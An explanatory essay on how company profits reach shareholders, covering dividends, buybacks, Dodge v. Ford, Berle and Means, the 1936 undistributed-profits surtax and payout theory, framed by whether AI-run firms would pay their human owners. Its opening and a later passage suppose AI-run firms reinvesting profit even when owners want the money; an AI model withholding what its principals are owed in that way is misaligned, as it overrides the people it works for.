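# Retained earnings, payouts and whether the profits of AI-run firms would reach human owners

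## How a company's profit becomes money its owners can spend

A company's profit is what remains of its revenue after its costs. The profit belongs to the company, and its shareholders, the people and institutions that own its shares, can't spend any of it until the company sends them cash or someone else buys their shares. The company can send cash by paying a dividend, which is the same amount per share for every shareholder, or through a buyback, in which it buys its own shares from shareholders who want to sell. Dividends and buybacks together are called payout. The profit a company keeps is called retained earnings, and it may use that money to buy new buildings and equipment, invest in other businesses or repay debt, or it may leave the money in the bank.

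Some large companies have paid out little or nothing for decades, and judges, economists and legislators have argued for more than a century over whether shareholders gain or lose by it. The same question arises for AI-run firms, in which AI systems make the main decisions, including what to do with the profit, whoever owns the shares. If such firms reinvested every dollar forever, their human owners might hold enormously valuable shares but receive nothing to live on. Whether never paying out would leave owners in that position depends largely on law and on how managers behave, but partly on arithmetic about who pays whom.

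### What a share entitles its holder to

The U.S. Supreme Court gave an unusually clear account of what a shareholder owns in *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920), a tax case. The Standard Oil Company of California had about $50 million of stock outstanding and had invested $45 million of past profits in the business. In 1916 it gave its shareholders one new share for every two they held. Macomber, who owned 2,200 shares, got 1,100 more, and the government wanted to tax them as income. The Court ruled that they were not income, because the company had parted with nothing and she owned the same fraction of it as before.

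To reach that result, the Court had to define a share. A share carries a vote at shareholders' meetings, a right to dividends if and when the directors declare them, and a proportionate part of whatever is left after creditors are paid if the company winds up. It gives no claim on any particular dollar of profit. Until a dividend or a winding-up, the holder has "no right to withdraw, only the right to persist", and anyone who wants to leave has to sell. Profits are also not usually held as cash. The Court noted that a growing business can succeed for years and still be unable to pay dividends close to its profits, because the money is tied up in plant, inventory and unpaid customer bills.

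The board of directors, which shareholders ordinarily elect to oversee the company, decides whether to pay out money. Many large American companies have their legal home in Delaware. Section 170 of the state's corporation law, as published by FindLaw, provides that directors "may declare and pay dividends" out of the company's surplus or, if it has none, out of recent net profits. The law firm Morris Nichols reads the section as giving this power to the board alone, within any limits in the company's charter. Shareholders have no right to a dividend unless the charter grants one, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 170*. Buybacks face a similar limit, and directors who breach it are personally liable, according to Directors & Boards' *Revaluing Assets and Liabilities When Paying Dividends or Repurchasing Shares*. These limits protect lenders from excessive payouts, but section 170 sets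 no minimum payout to protect shareholders.

A share can also carry votes without any claim on the company's money. The AI developer Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares that have votes but no economic rights. A trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most remaining matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that buyers of the ordinary Class A shares will generally be unable to change the outcome of any vote. The co-founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, so they would share in any dividend. The trust would receive nothing from its special share, although it elects most of the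 directors who would declare the dividend.

### Two meanings of free cash flow

Profit and cash are different. A company can record a sale before the customer pays, and it can spend cash today on a factory whose cost it charges against profit over twenty years. To estimate how much a company could pay out, analysts therefore look at free cash flow, a term with two meanings.

In the accounting sense, free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital spending. Staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission call this the typical calculation, in guidance that PwC reproduces. American accounting rules do not define the term, though, and the National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) found that large companies calculate it differently.

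The economist Michael Jensen defined free cash flow more strictly in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. The cost of capital is the return shareholders could earn elsewhere at the same risk. If that return is 8%, a project that earns 5% shows an accounting profit but leaves the owners worse off than a payout would have.

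Either measure of free cash flow can be large while the other is zero. If a company brings in $100 from its operations and spends all of it on data centers, its accounting free cash flow is zero. But if none of those data centers will earn the cost of capital, its free cash flow in Jensen's sense is $100, and the owners would have been better off receiving all of it. If the company instead spends $60, banks $40 and passes up $40 worth of excellent projects, the accounting figure is $40 and Jensen's is zero. Outsiders can calculate the accounting figure from the company's books, but Jensen's depends on a judgment about projects they mostly cannot see.

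### Ten owners and $100

Suppose ten people own one share each in a company that has $100 in cash and a business worth $900. The company is worth $1,000, so each share is worth $100.

If the company pays the $100 as a dividend, each owner gets $10. The company now consists only of the $900 business, and each share is worth $90. If it spends the $100 on a buyback instead, one owner sells a share for $100 and drops out, and the other nine own the $900 business between them, at $100 a share. (The company could also buy a tenth of a share from everybody. Each owner would then have $10 in cash and nine-tenths of a share worth $90, which is the dividend over again.)

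If the company keeps the cash, an owner who wants $10 to spend can still sell a tenth of a share to another owner. This leaves the seller as well off as a dividend would. But the buyer then has $10 less to spend, so the ten owners together have no more to spend than before.

| What the company does with $100 | Cash the ten receive as a group | What they still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a dividend | $100 | Ten shares at $90 |
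| Buys back one share | $100 | Nine shares at $100 |
| Keeps the cash | Nothing | Ten shares at $100 |

Every row adds up to $1,000, so a single investor with a stockbroker may hardly care which one the company picks. (The last row assumes that $100 kept in the company is worth $100 to its owners, which is true only if the company will use the money well enough.) But the owners as a group receive $100 to live on in each of the first two rows and nothing in the last.

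### Adding up the cash for owners as a group

The same reasoning works for any group of owners, whether the ten people above or all the human shareholders in the world. In any year:

**Spendable cash from companies = dividends + buybacks − new shares bought from companies + sales of shares to buyers outside the group**

The last term is net of any shares the group buys from outsiders. Trades inside the group do not appear, because one member receives what another pays. The first three terms make up net payout.

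New shares carry a minus sign because when a company issues shares (creates and sells them), money moves from investors to the company. In Anthropic's offering, the company will sell new shares and keep the proceeds. Some existing holders will also sell shares, and Anthropic states that it will receive none of that money. Young companies can raise a great deal of cash by issuing shares before they return any to investors. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

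Owners as a group cannot turn their shares into cash by trading with one another. An individual can sell an investment on the stock exchange, but the community still holds the railway or mine after the shares change hands. Keynes made this point in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), where he wrote that there is "no such thing as liquidity of investment for the community as ...".

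### Why a higher share price does not pay for everyone

Suppose the share price of the ten-owner company doubles to $200 while the business and its future payouts stay the same. The ten owners' shares are now worth $2,000 in total on paper. An owner who sells half a share gets $100 instead of the $50 it would have fetched the day before, and the extra $50 comes from the buyer. If all ten owners try to sell at once to pay for a holiday, they will find no buyers among themselves at any price near $200.

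Economists have disagreed about what to make of such gains. Some treat any rise in asset prices as a transfer to the wealthy. Others dismiss a rise without higher cash flows as a paper gain that changes nobody's real income. Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Asset-Price Redistribution*, argue that each camp has half the story. They ask what a change in price is worth to a person when the asset's payouts stay fixed. In the simplest version of their model, with two periods and one asset, the answer is

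gain = (shares held before − shares held after) × change in price.

When a share's price rises but its future dividends stay the same, people who sell gain and people who buy lose. Someone who does neither is no better off, even though their wealth has gone up. The higher price also means a lower return from then on, and for a person who never trades the two effects cancel. In the baseline model, the gains and losses across everyone sum to zero.

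Fagereng and colleagues then applied a fuller version to records of asset transactions in Norway from 1994 to 2019. Revaluation raised almost everyone's wealth on paper, by 16.4% on average, but the average gain in welfare was about 0.0% of wealth. The welfare gain was $273,000 at the 99th percentile, and the loss was $185,000 at the 1st. Houses and debt had the largest price changes, so little of this evidence is about shares, but the same logic applies to any asset.

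There are two qualifications. When a price rises because the company will pay out more later, the owners are truly richer, provided the payouts arrive. An owner can also borrow against expensive shares without selling any. The lender has to supply that money and will want it back, so borrowing doesn't solve the problem for the group as a whole, but it can help people who were short of credit. Once Fagereng and colleagues allow for this effect, the gains no longer have to sum to zero.

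### When the buyer is a company or an AI system

The remaining case is sales to outsiders, where the result depends on who the outsider is. Norwegian households did gain as a group, but at the expense of their government, which was building up savings in its sovereign wealth fund. Fagereng and colleagues point out that these households will eventually bear that cost, because the government will have less to give them.

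If a second company, also owned by people, pays $100 in cash for one of the ten shares, the seller can spend the $100. The money came out of a company's account, so for human owners as a group the purchase works like a buyback. Jensen saw some good in the oil industry's disastrous acquisitions for this reason. The oil companies' shareholders lost money on them, but the deals moved cash to the shareholders of the acquired companies, and he thought the oil companies would otherwise have wasted it. Takeovers can therefore get retained profit to people even if no company pays a dividend, but only when the buyer pays in cash. A buyer that pays with its own shares gives the sellers different shares instead of money. Either way, people then own the acquired business only through the buyer, and if it never pays out, the business's future dividends stop at the buyer.

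An AI system that could own property and had its own money would be fully an outsider. If the ten owners of a $1,000 company each sold the system a tenth of a share, they would receive $100 in total and keep nine-tenths of the company, worth $900. They would have the same amount in dollars as after the dividend, but the AI system would now own a tenth of the company.

If the human owners sell a tenth of their remaining shares every year, their stake falls below half at the seventh sale and to about 12% at the twentieth. If the company grows by about 11% a year, each sale still brings in $100 and the remaining stake is still worth $900. People could live on such sales for a very long time, as long as the growth continued, buyers kept buying, and the economy produced something for them to spend the money on. But they would lose control of the company. The Supreme Court noted in 1920 that a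 60% owner who sold the new shares from a 50% stock dividend would be left with a 40% minority stake.

### Owners who choose to reinvest and owners who cannot get paid

The ten owners may receive nothing in a given year for either of two reasons. They may all expect the company to use the $100 very well, and be able to elect a new board if they change their minds. In that case they are saving, just as if the company had paid them the $100 and they had spent it all on new shares. Or all ten may want the money but be unable to replace a board that refuses to pay it. The accounts look the same in both cases, so a long record without dividends is weak evidence that owners cannot make a company pay them. To tell the cases apart, one has to know what would happen if the owners demanded payment.

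Shareholders often have only partial control over payouts. In *Equilibrium Asset Prices under Imperfect Corporate Control*, Dow, Gorton and Krishnamurthy (2003) model managers who would rather invest all free cash flow than distribute it. Shareholders in the model know this but can raise payouts only at a cost to themselves, so they accept some reinvestment they dislike when stopping it would cost more than it would bring in.

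Investors who buy shares voluntarily can also find later that they have no way to force a payout. The rocket company SpaceX told prospective buyers in May 2026 that it did not expect to pay dividends "in the foreseeable future" and that a single shareholder or group would hold more than half the votes, according to Satellite Today's *SpaceX's IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company's Financials* (2026). Its share offering the next month was still set to be the largest ever, at $75 billion, as Dina (2026) wrote in *SpaceX IPO*. Once investors have bought, they cannot outvote the controlling holder, and their only way to get cash before a payout is to sell their shares to someone else. One investor can do that, but they cannot all do it in the same year.

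The fear about AI-run firms is that they would keep reinvesting their profits even when their owners wanted the money. People who let such a firm compound their savings, and who can make it pay out when they want, are rich in the ordinary sense.

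## Courts, Berle and Means, and the tax on undistributed profits, 1916–1939

Shareholders who cannot outvote a board can still sue it. In the best-known American suit over dividends, begun in November 1916, John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the Ford Motor Company, asked a Michigan court to make it pay larger ones. They won, but very few shareholders have won such an order since. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the owners of most large companies had lost control of them. In 1936 Congress taxed undistributed profits to push companies to pay them out.

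### The Dodge brothers' suit

The Michigan Supreme Court's opinion in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919) sets out Ford's finances. The founders had put in $100,000 in 1903, about half of it in cash. By 1916 the company was paying a regular dividend of $1.2 million a year, and since 1911 it had paid another $41 million in special dividends. In the year to July 1916 it sold 472,350 cars and earned a profit of about $60 million. Its surplus, the accumulated profit on its books, stood at about $112 million. Much of that was invested in factories and materials, but the company had nearly $54 million in cash and municipal bonds.

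Henry Ford owned 58% of the shares and controlled the board. In the summer of 1916 he decided that the company would pay only the regular dividend indefinitely. The rest of the profit would go towards roughly doubling the main factory and building a plant on the River Rouge to smelt iron ore. The company also cut the price of its car from $440 to $360, although it could already sell more cars than it could make. Justice Ostrander, who wrote the court's opinion, estimated that the company gave up at least $48 million a year in revenue by cutting the price.

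In his written defense, Ford gave ordinary business reasons. Orders were running ahead of production, he disliked borrowing, and he wanted enough cash to get through a slump without mass layoffs. But he had told a newspaper that his ambition was to employ more men and help them build their lives and homes. At the trial, whose transcript Kawaguchi has published, he testified that the company existed to do "as much good as we can, everywhere, for everybody concerned", and only incidentally to make money. The law professor Todd Henderson ranks this among the worst testimony any corporate defendant has given.

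The trial judge gave the Dodges most of what they wanted. He ordered a dividend of $19,275,385.96, which was half the company's cash less $7 million in special dividends paid since the suit began. He also banned the smelter and capped the company's total assets. Once assets reached the cap, the company would have had to pay any further earnings to shareholders.

The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the order to pay the dividend and reversed the rest. It upheld the dividend mainly because the company had far more money than its plans required. The directors' plans would cost about $24 million. Even if the company had spent all of that on the first day, it would have had nearly $30 million left, and car sales brought in more cash every day. So even if the expansion was a good idea, it did not explain why the company was keeping so much. The court deferred to the directors on the expansion itself,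 because "judges are not business experts" and a large company has to plan for a long future.

Ford's own share of the payment he had resisted came to about $11 million, and the Dodges' to about $1.9 million.

The case is famous for another passage, in which Ostrander wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders". He said directors may choose how to pursue that end but may not replace it with another or hold back profits to pay for something else. Three of the eight justices agreed that the company had to pay but would not endorse everything he said about dividends. The company's finances alone would have supported the order. *The Neoliberal Corporate Purpose of Dodge v. Ford and Shareholder Primacy* (Rhee 2023) argues that the passage was a political aside in an ordinary dispute between a majority owner and a minority.

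### How the minority shareholders got their money

Many lawyers have read the case as a squeeze-out, in which Ford cut the dividend so that the Dodges would sell him their shares cheaply. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, doubts that this was the main motive. Ford was spending far more on the River Rouge plant and his $5-a-day wage than he could have saved on the Dodges' shares. Roe thinks Ford was protecting a near-monopoly in cheap cars, and that saying so in court would have offended his workers and customers.

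The company did need cash. It had paid out 66% of its profit in 1915, and Roe calculates that continuing at that rate would have left it with almost nothing by 1917. Roe therefore finds the ruling incoherent, because the court let Ford build his plant but took away much of the money he meant to use for it. This objection is fair against a permanent 66% payout, but the court ordered only a single payment. Ford could also have borrowed, though he hated doing so.

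After losing the case, Ford resigned his posts and threatened to leave the company for good. The minority shareholders feared the company would be worth less without him, so they sold. The Dodges received $25 million and the minority as a whole received $106 million, much of which Ford borrowed from banks. The minority's part of the court-ordered dividend had been only about $8 million. Most of their cash therefore came from selling their shares, which left no minority shareholders to sue Ford over later dividends.

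### Why courts seldom order dividends

Ostrander applied an existing rule to the Dodges' case. Under that rule, directors alone decide on dividends, but a court will overrule them for fraud, or when the company could pay without harming its business and the refusal is so unreasonable that it amounts to bad faith.

This is one use of the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed their decision would benefit the company. A shareholder must overcome that presumption before a judge will look closely at the decision, and showing that a dividend would have been wiser is not enough. In *Moskowitz v. Bantrell*, a 1963 suit over the surplus of the company Filtrol, the Delaware court required proof of "fraud or gross abuse of discretion".

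That standard is hard to meet even in a small family company, where a minority shareholder usually has no market for its shares. McCleary, Inc., a snack food maker, had seven shareholders, five of whom were descendants of the founder and made up the whole board. Another shareholder, the Buckley Family Trust, was frustrated by how little its shares had earned and sued for a dividend, according to a 2020 opinion by Chancellor Bouchard of the Delaware Court of Chancery. He dismissed the claim, according to Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Claims Seeking to Compel a Dividend Declaration*.

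Shareholders of public companies have had even less success in court. In roughly the century before the mid-1990s, no American court ordered a manager-controlled public company to raise the dividend on its common stock. Rhee found that other courts cited the Ford case only 70 times between 1919 and 2019, 8 of them for the statement about stockholders' profit. (Law reviews cited it 1,145 times.) Henderson, whom Rhee quotes, believes that courts today would refuse to order a dividend even after testimony as bad as Ford's. Few directors would give such testimony now anyway, because judges rarely question a director who says the money is for growth.

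Judges have good reasons to hold back from ordering dividends. To order one, a court has to decide how much cash the company needs, which depends on plans that judges have said they are in no position to assess. *Leaving Delaware* (2025) also argues that because shareholders can replace managers as well as sue them, courts have to decide which complaints to hear and which to leave to a vote. The business judgment rule limits courts to cases where directors have a conflict of interest. By the late twentieth century, judges were telling dissatisfied shareholders to vote or to sell, according to Financial History (2022).

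Shareholders cannot all get cash by selling their shares to one another, but they could if enough of them voted together to change the board.

### Berle and Means on owners without control

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means, both at Columbia University, argued that most of the largest American companies had no shareholder with enough votes to control the board. The Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, had so many shareholders that the largest owned about a third of one percent. Nobody with a stake that small would pay to campaign against the board, and most shareholders signed the form that let management vote on their behalf. The managers could therefore in effect choose the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

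Means produced the statistics, which he also used in his Harvard dissertation, as Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, notes. He took the 200 largest American companies outside finance and asked who could select the board of each. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, sets out five types of control. In the book's version, which traces control up through holding companies, the results were:

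| Who controlled the company | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management, with no large owner | 44% | 58% |
| A group using a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| A minority owner with a large stake | 23% | 14% |
| A majority owner | 5% | 2% |
| An owner of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |

Receivers ran the remaining 1%. The legal devices included shares without votes and chains of holding companies. Through one such chain, the Van Sweringen brothers controlled railroads worth more than $2 billion with an investment of under $20 million. Anthropic's trust, with its one special share, would also count as a legal device.

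Berle's part of the book dealt with what controllers could do with the shareholders' money. Directors could refuse to pay a dividend. Less visibly, they could choose how quickly to write off a factory, which changed the company's reported profit. They could sell new shares cheaply to favored buyers, which shrank everyone else's fraction of the company. If the company had several classes of shares, they could sometimes shift profit from one class to another. Shareholders still had a legal interest in the profits, but how much they received depended heavily on people they had not really chosen.

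Berle and Means then asked who ought to get the profits. Under traditional property law, everything belonged to the shareholders. But one economic case for profit is that it rewards people for using property well, and these shareholders no longer decided how it was used. Paying them more than it took to keep them investing would not make the company better run. Berle and Means did not want managers to keep the surplus either. They suggested that the community might come to insist on a share for workers and the public, with managers acting as neutral administrators. Tsuk's *From Pluralism to Individualism* recounts that they thought the large corporation might even supersede the state as the main form of social organization.

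The 44% figure is less reliable than it looks. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out in *Corporate Ownership and Control* (1974) that Berle and Means often lacked good information on who held the shares, and classified a company as management-controlled when they could not find an owner. By his count, they had firm evidence of management control for only 22% of the 200 companies. A family can also spread its shares among trusts and relatives, so that no single holder on the register appears to have control. Still, managers did control the Pennsylvania Railroad and other companies like it.

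A bigger difficulty is that Berle and Means's table classifies companies by who controlled them but contains nothing about dividends. Ford Motor in 1916 would have been classified as majority-owned, and it was keeping about 95% of its profit. An owner with firm control can withhold dividends from the other shareholders just as a manager can. George Stigler and Claire Friedland, in *The Literature of Economics* (1983), went back to data from the period and found no clear sign that management-controlled companies earned less than the others. Later economists built theories around managers who prefer growth to payouts, but Berle and Means had shown only that many managers were free to act on such a preference.

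### The surtax of 1936

In March 1936 President Roosevelt asked Congress to tax the profits that companies kept. The government needed money because the Supreme Court had just struck down a farm tax and Congress had voted to pay a bonus to veterans. Rich shareholders could also avoid much tax by leaving profits inside a company, since companies paid at most 15% while the top rate on personal income had reached 79%. Some of Roosevelt's advisers also blamed managers for having spent retained profits on too many factories in the 1920s, and wanted shareholders to receive the money and decide whether to reinvest it.

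Roosevelt had proposed to replace the corporate income tax altogether. Congress kept it and added a smaller surtax on undistributed profits, with rates that rose with the fraction of its income a company held back:

| Part of the year's income kept | Surtax rate |
|---|---|
| First 10% | 7% |
| Next 10% | 12% |
| Next 20% | 17% |
| Next 20% | 22% |
| Anything above 60% | 27% |

A company with $100 of income after ordinary tax paid no surtax if it distributed all of it. If it kept $30, it owed $3.60, and if it kept everything, it owed $20.50. The surtax was the same whether the company spent the retained money on a new factory or left it in the bank.

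Business groups strongly opposed the surtax on undistributed profits, arguing that it penalized companies for saving against bad times. They also said it fell hardest on small and growing firms and on firms with debts to repay, which could not easily raise money from investors. When a severe recession began in 1937, they blamed the surtax. Some later economic modeling supports the claim that it helped cause that year's fall in investment, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other tax increases. *Economic Impact of Tax Changes, 1920–1939* notes that Congress also raised taxes on dividends, capital gains and large estates during the mid-1930s. Congress cut the surtax to a token 2.5% in 1938 and let it expire at the end of 1939.

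Shareholders seem to have viewed the tax more favorably. William Christie and Vikram Nanda found in *Free Cash Flow, Shareholder Value, and the Undistributed Profits Tax of 1936 and 1937* (1994) that share prices rose on average at the unexpected news of the tax, and rose most at companies with low payouts. A new tax on companies would normally lower their share prices. The most likely explanation for the rise is that investors expected larger dividends and thought managers had been wasting some of the profits they kept.

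But some companies kept retaining profits and paid the tax. Calomiris and Hubbard (1995), in *Tax Policy, Internal Finance, and Investment*, used these companies' choices to estimate how much each valued its own cash. A company that paid 27 cents in tax on a dollar it could have distributed must have been very keen to keep it. They found that investment by the companies paying the highest rates rose and fell with their cash flow, even after allowing for differences in their opportunities. The other companies' investment did not depend on cash flow in this way.

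Calomiris and Hubbard take this as evidence that outside money was expensive for the companies that paid the most surtax. That fits the complaint that the surtax hurt firms with good projects and no easy way to fund them. But managers who spend whatever cash they have, on good projects or bad, would produce much the same pattern, so cash-flow figures alone cannot show which kind of company was paying the tax.

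Hubbard and Reiss (1989), in *Corporate Payouts and the Tax Price of Corporate Retentions*, report that companies also avoided the tax by manipulating the timing of expenses and delaying the recording of revenue to reduce their taxable profit. Hubbard and Reiss conclude that any rule forcing managers to pay out free cash flow, in Jensen's sense, would first have to get managers to reveal how much of it there was.

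### The tax on unreasonable accumulation

The accumulated earnings tax, a narrower penalty than the surtax, is still in force. It applies to a company that keeps profits so that its shareholders avoid income tax. The current U.S. Code's *Corporations Improperly Accumulating Surplus* sets the rate at 20% of the year's improperly accumulated income, on top of other taxes. The rate was 15% in the 2009 edition of the U.S. Code, and before 1988 it reached 38.5%, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Corporations Used to Avoid Income Tax on Shareholders*.

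Most of the argument in these cases is about what a company needs. As Justice Blackmun explained for the U.S. Supreme Court, the law presumes that a company meant to avoid tax if it has accumulated more than "the reasonable needs of the business", unless the company can show otherwise. Those needs include reasonable plans for the future, and most companies can accumulate $250,000 before they have to justify anything. ThinkAdvisor's *What Is the Accumulated Earnings Tax?* (2024) explains that since 1984 the tax has applied to ordinary corporations regardless of how many shareholders they have. In practice it has mainly worried companies with a few rich owners, because a public company with a million shareholders can credibly say that it did not retain profits to reduce their taxes.

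Companies have the strongest incentive to accumulate earnings when their tax rates are much lower than those of individuals. *A resurgence of the accumulated earnings tax?* (The Tax Adviser, 2022) discusses whether the penalty might matter again.

### Ford's plan under each law

Ford Motor made $60 million in 1916 and paid out about $3 million. The Michigan court could order another $19.3 million in dividends because the company had more cash than its plans required. If Henry Ford had approved another $30 million of factories before the Dodges sued, the court would have found little left to distribute, because the judges had said they would not overrule his decisions to build factories.

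The accumulated earnings tax has the same weakness. It might have applied to Ford's idle cash, but probably not to the money for the River Rouge plant, which Ford could plausibly say it needed because it could not keep up with orders. A company that can always point to a reasonable next project is fairly safe from both.

The 1936 surtax would have cost Ford about $11 million that year, whatever he planned to build, unless he paid dividends to shareholders. But if he wanted the plant badly enough, he could have paid the tax instead. The $11 million would then have gone to the Treasury, and the Dodges would have received nothing extra. To ensure that shareholders get the cash, a law has to require the dividend itself, as some countries' laws later did.

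## When a retained profit is worth as much as a dividend, 1956–2006

Where no law requires a dividend, directors decide how much to pay. In the 1950s the economist John Lintner interviewed three to five senior people at each of 28 American companies about how they decided. As Kowerski (2025) recounts in *Lintner's Dividend Partial Adjustment Model on Aggregate Data*, they aimed to pay out a certain fraction of profit over the long run. But they disliked cutting dividends, so when profits rose they at first raised the dividend only part of the way toward that fraction.

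Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, had described much the same policy to the *New York Times* in 1935, according to *Corporate Payout Policy* (DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner, 2008). He said the company tried to pay out as much of its earnings as the needs of the business allowed, but that once it had declared a dividend rate, it was desirable to maintain it.

Lintner (1956) put what he had heard into an equation:

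**change in dividend = constant + speed × (target fraction × this year's profit − last year's dividend)**

A positive constant means that companies are more reluctant to cut dividends than to raise them. Lintner fitted the equation to profits and dividends from 1918 to 1941, leaving out 1936 and 1937, when the surtax on undistributed profits was at its full rates. The target came to 50% of profit and the speed to 30% a year. (A second definition of profit gave 68% and 21%.)

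Suppose a company earns $100 a year and pays out $50, and its profit then doubles permanently. If we ignore the constant, its target dividend rises to $100. But it pays only $65 in the first year, $75.50 in the second and about $83 in the third. Over the whole adjustment, it keeps about $117 more than if it had raised its dividend to $100 immediately.

Managers still behave partly like this. *Payout policy in the 21st century* (Brav, Graham and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 384 financial executives. Of those whose companies paid dividends, 94% said they tried to avoid reducing them. About 65% would rather raise outside money for a profitable project than cut the dividend, while only 16% of those whose companies bought back shares would rather do so than cut buybacks. The executives cared less about a target fraction of profit than Lintner's managers had. Brav and colleagues also fitted his equation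 to individual companies resembling those in their survey. The median target fell from 35% of profit in 1950–1964 to 21% in 1984–2002, and the median speed of adjustment toward the target fell from 74% a year to 37%.

Lintner had described how companies set dividends. He had not worked out whether shareholders lose anything by waiting for the $117.

### How the dividend drops out of a company's value

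Most people in finance at the time believed that a company that paid out too little would see its share price fall, as the economist Douglas Diamond recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* (2015). Economists also disagreed about what a share price reflects. In *Dividends, Earnings, and Stock Prices*, Gordon set out to test whether investors pay for a company's dividends, its profits or both. If the price at which investors could later sell a share would itself depend on the dividends or profits people expected by then, Gordon saw no need to treat that price as a separate possibility, even though many investors would have said it was what they were paying for.

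In 1961 Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani showed that valuing a company by its dividends or by its profits gives the same answer, as long as one subtracts from profit the money the company reinvests. They also showed that, under certain conditions, changing the dividend leaves the company's value exactly where it was. DeAngelo and Karpoff (2026), in *MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance*, set out most of these conditions:

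- The company has already chosen its investments, and the dividend does not affect them.
- Nobody pays tax, and it costs nothing to issue or trade shares.
- Share prices reflect everything that anyone knows, including the managers, and no single investor or company is big enough to move the market.

The proof also needs all the cash left after investment to reach the shareholders, which later became the main point of dispute.

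This year a company generates cash X from its operations, invests I, pays a dividend D and raises S by selling new shares. If it buys back shares, S is negative. Its shares are worth V today and will be worth V′ in a year, and its cost of capital is k.

**Step 1.** Today's owners will receive D. At the end of the year the new shareholders will hold shares worth S, so today's owners will have the rest, V′ − S. A fair price today is the value of both, discounted by a year:

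V = (D + V′ − S) / (1 + k)

**Step 2.** The money coming into the company equals the money going out, so X + S = I + D. The company therefore has to raise S = I + D − X.

**Step 3.** Putting that into the first equation gives

V = (D + V′ − I − D + X) / (1 + k) = (X − I + V′) / (1 + k)

The dividend, D, has cancelled out. A higher D gives today's owners more cash, but the company has to raise the same extra amount by selling new shares, so they own a smaller part of it. V′ depends in the same way on the following year's cash and investment, so the same steps remove that year's dividend and every later one.

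Suppose a company takes in $100, has $60 of projects to fund and will be worth $1,060 at the end of the year. At a cost of capital of 10%, it is worth $1,000 today. It could pay the remaining $40 as a dividend, pay a larger dividend and sell shares to fund its projects, or pay no dividend and buy back shares.

| Dividend | New shares sold | Shares bought back | Value of today's owners' remaining shares | Cash and shares together |
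|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $0 | $0 | $1,060 | $1,100 |
| $100 | $60 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| $0 | $0 | $40 | $1,060 | $1,100 |

Net payout is $40 in every row. Under the Miller–Modigliani theorem, a company can choose any dividend, but once it has fixed its investments, the net amount it pays to shareholders is fixed too. The policies compared in the theorem therefore all give owners as a group the same cash.

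Real companies break these conditions. Some executives interviewed by Brav and colleagues said they would pass up worthwhile projects before cutting the dividend, so at their companies the dividend did affect investment. Buybacks fit the theorem better, because companies mostly decide on them after choosing their investments. Tax can also make a retained dollar worth more than a dollar paid as a dividend. At the time of the survey, individual investors paid up to 40% tax on dividends but at most 20% on long-term gains. Most of the executives still said tax was not a dominant factor in their payout decisions.

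### What retained profit has to earn

Miller and Modigliani held investment fixed, but a company that cuts its dividend often does so to invest more. Whether its owners gain then depends on what the extra investment earns.

Suppose a company will earn E next year and always retains a fraction b of its profit, and that each retained dollar earns a return r forever. The first dividend is E(1 − b). The company reinvests bE, which adds rbE to the following year's profit, so profits and dividends both grow at the rate rb. Discounting each dividend at k and adding them all up gives the price:

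**P = E(1 − b) / (k − rb)**

This is the constant-growth formula, which finance textbooks usually name after Gordon. It works only if the company grows more slowly than the discount rate. With E = $10 and k = 10%, it gives the following prices:

| Return on retained profit | Price if the company retains nothing | Price if it retains half | Growth if it retains half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | $67 | 2.5% a year |
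| 10% | $100 | $100 | 5% a year |
| 15% | $100 | $200 | 7.5% a year |

Shareholders are equally well off whether a company retains a profit or pays it out, as long as the retained money earns exactly the cost of capital and eventually reaches them. With retention, their dividend starts at $5 instead of $10 and does not pass $10 until the sixteenth year, but the larger dividends after that make up for the wait. Shareholders also lose nothing on the $117 that the slowly adjusting company kept, if it meets the same two conditions.

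At a 5% return, the company is worth a third less. Each retained dollar produces 5 cents a year forever, and at a discount rate of 10% that income is worth only 50 cents. Profits still grow every year, so a manager could truthfully report record profits while making the shareholders poorer.

At a 15% return, shareholders would want the company to retain more than half. But if it retained two-thirds, it would grow at 10%, the same rate at which investors discount its dividends, and the formula would give an infinite price, which no company can have. Either its return on new investment will fall as it grows, or it will run out of good projects to fund.

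### Profit that stays in the company forever

If r and k are both 10%, the price is $100 whether the company retains half its profit or 99% of it. At 100% retention, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so a company that never pays a dividend needs a separate calculation.

If a company starts with $100 of capital, earns 10% a year and reinvests all its profits until it pays everything to its owners in year N, the payment will be $100 × 1.1ᴺ. Discounting at 10% divides that payment by 1.1ᴺ, so the owners' claim is worth $100 today whatever N is.

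| When the owners receive everything | Amount they receive | Value today if capital earns 10% | Value today if capital earns 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | $259 | $100 | $63 |
| Year 30 | $1,745 | $100 | $25 |
| Year 100 | $1.4 million | $100 | $1 |
| Never | Nothing | $0 | $0 |

(The amounts received are for capital earning 10%.)

At a 5% return, the claim loses value the longer owners wait, so a payment in the very distant future is worth little more than one that never comes. At a 10% return, the claim is worth $100 on paper however long they wait, even a thousand years, but nothing if the payment never comes.

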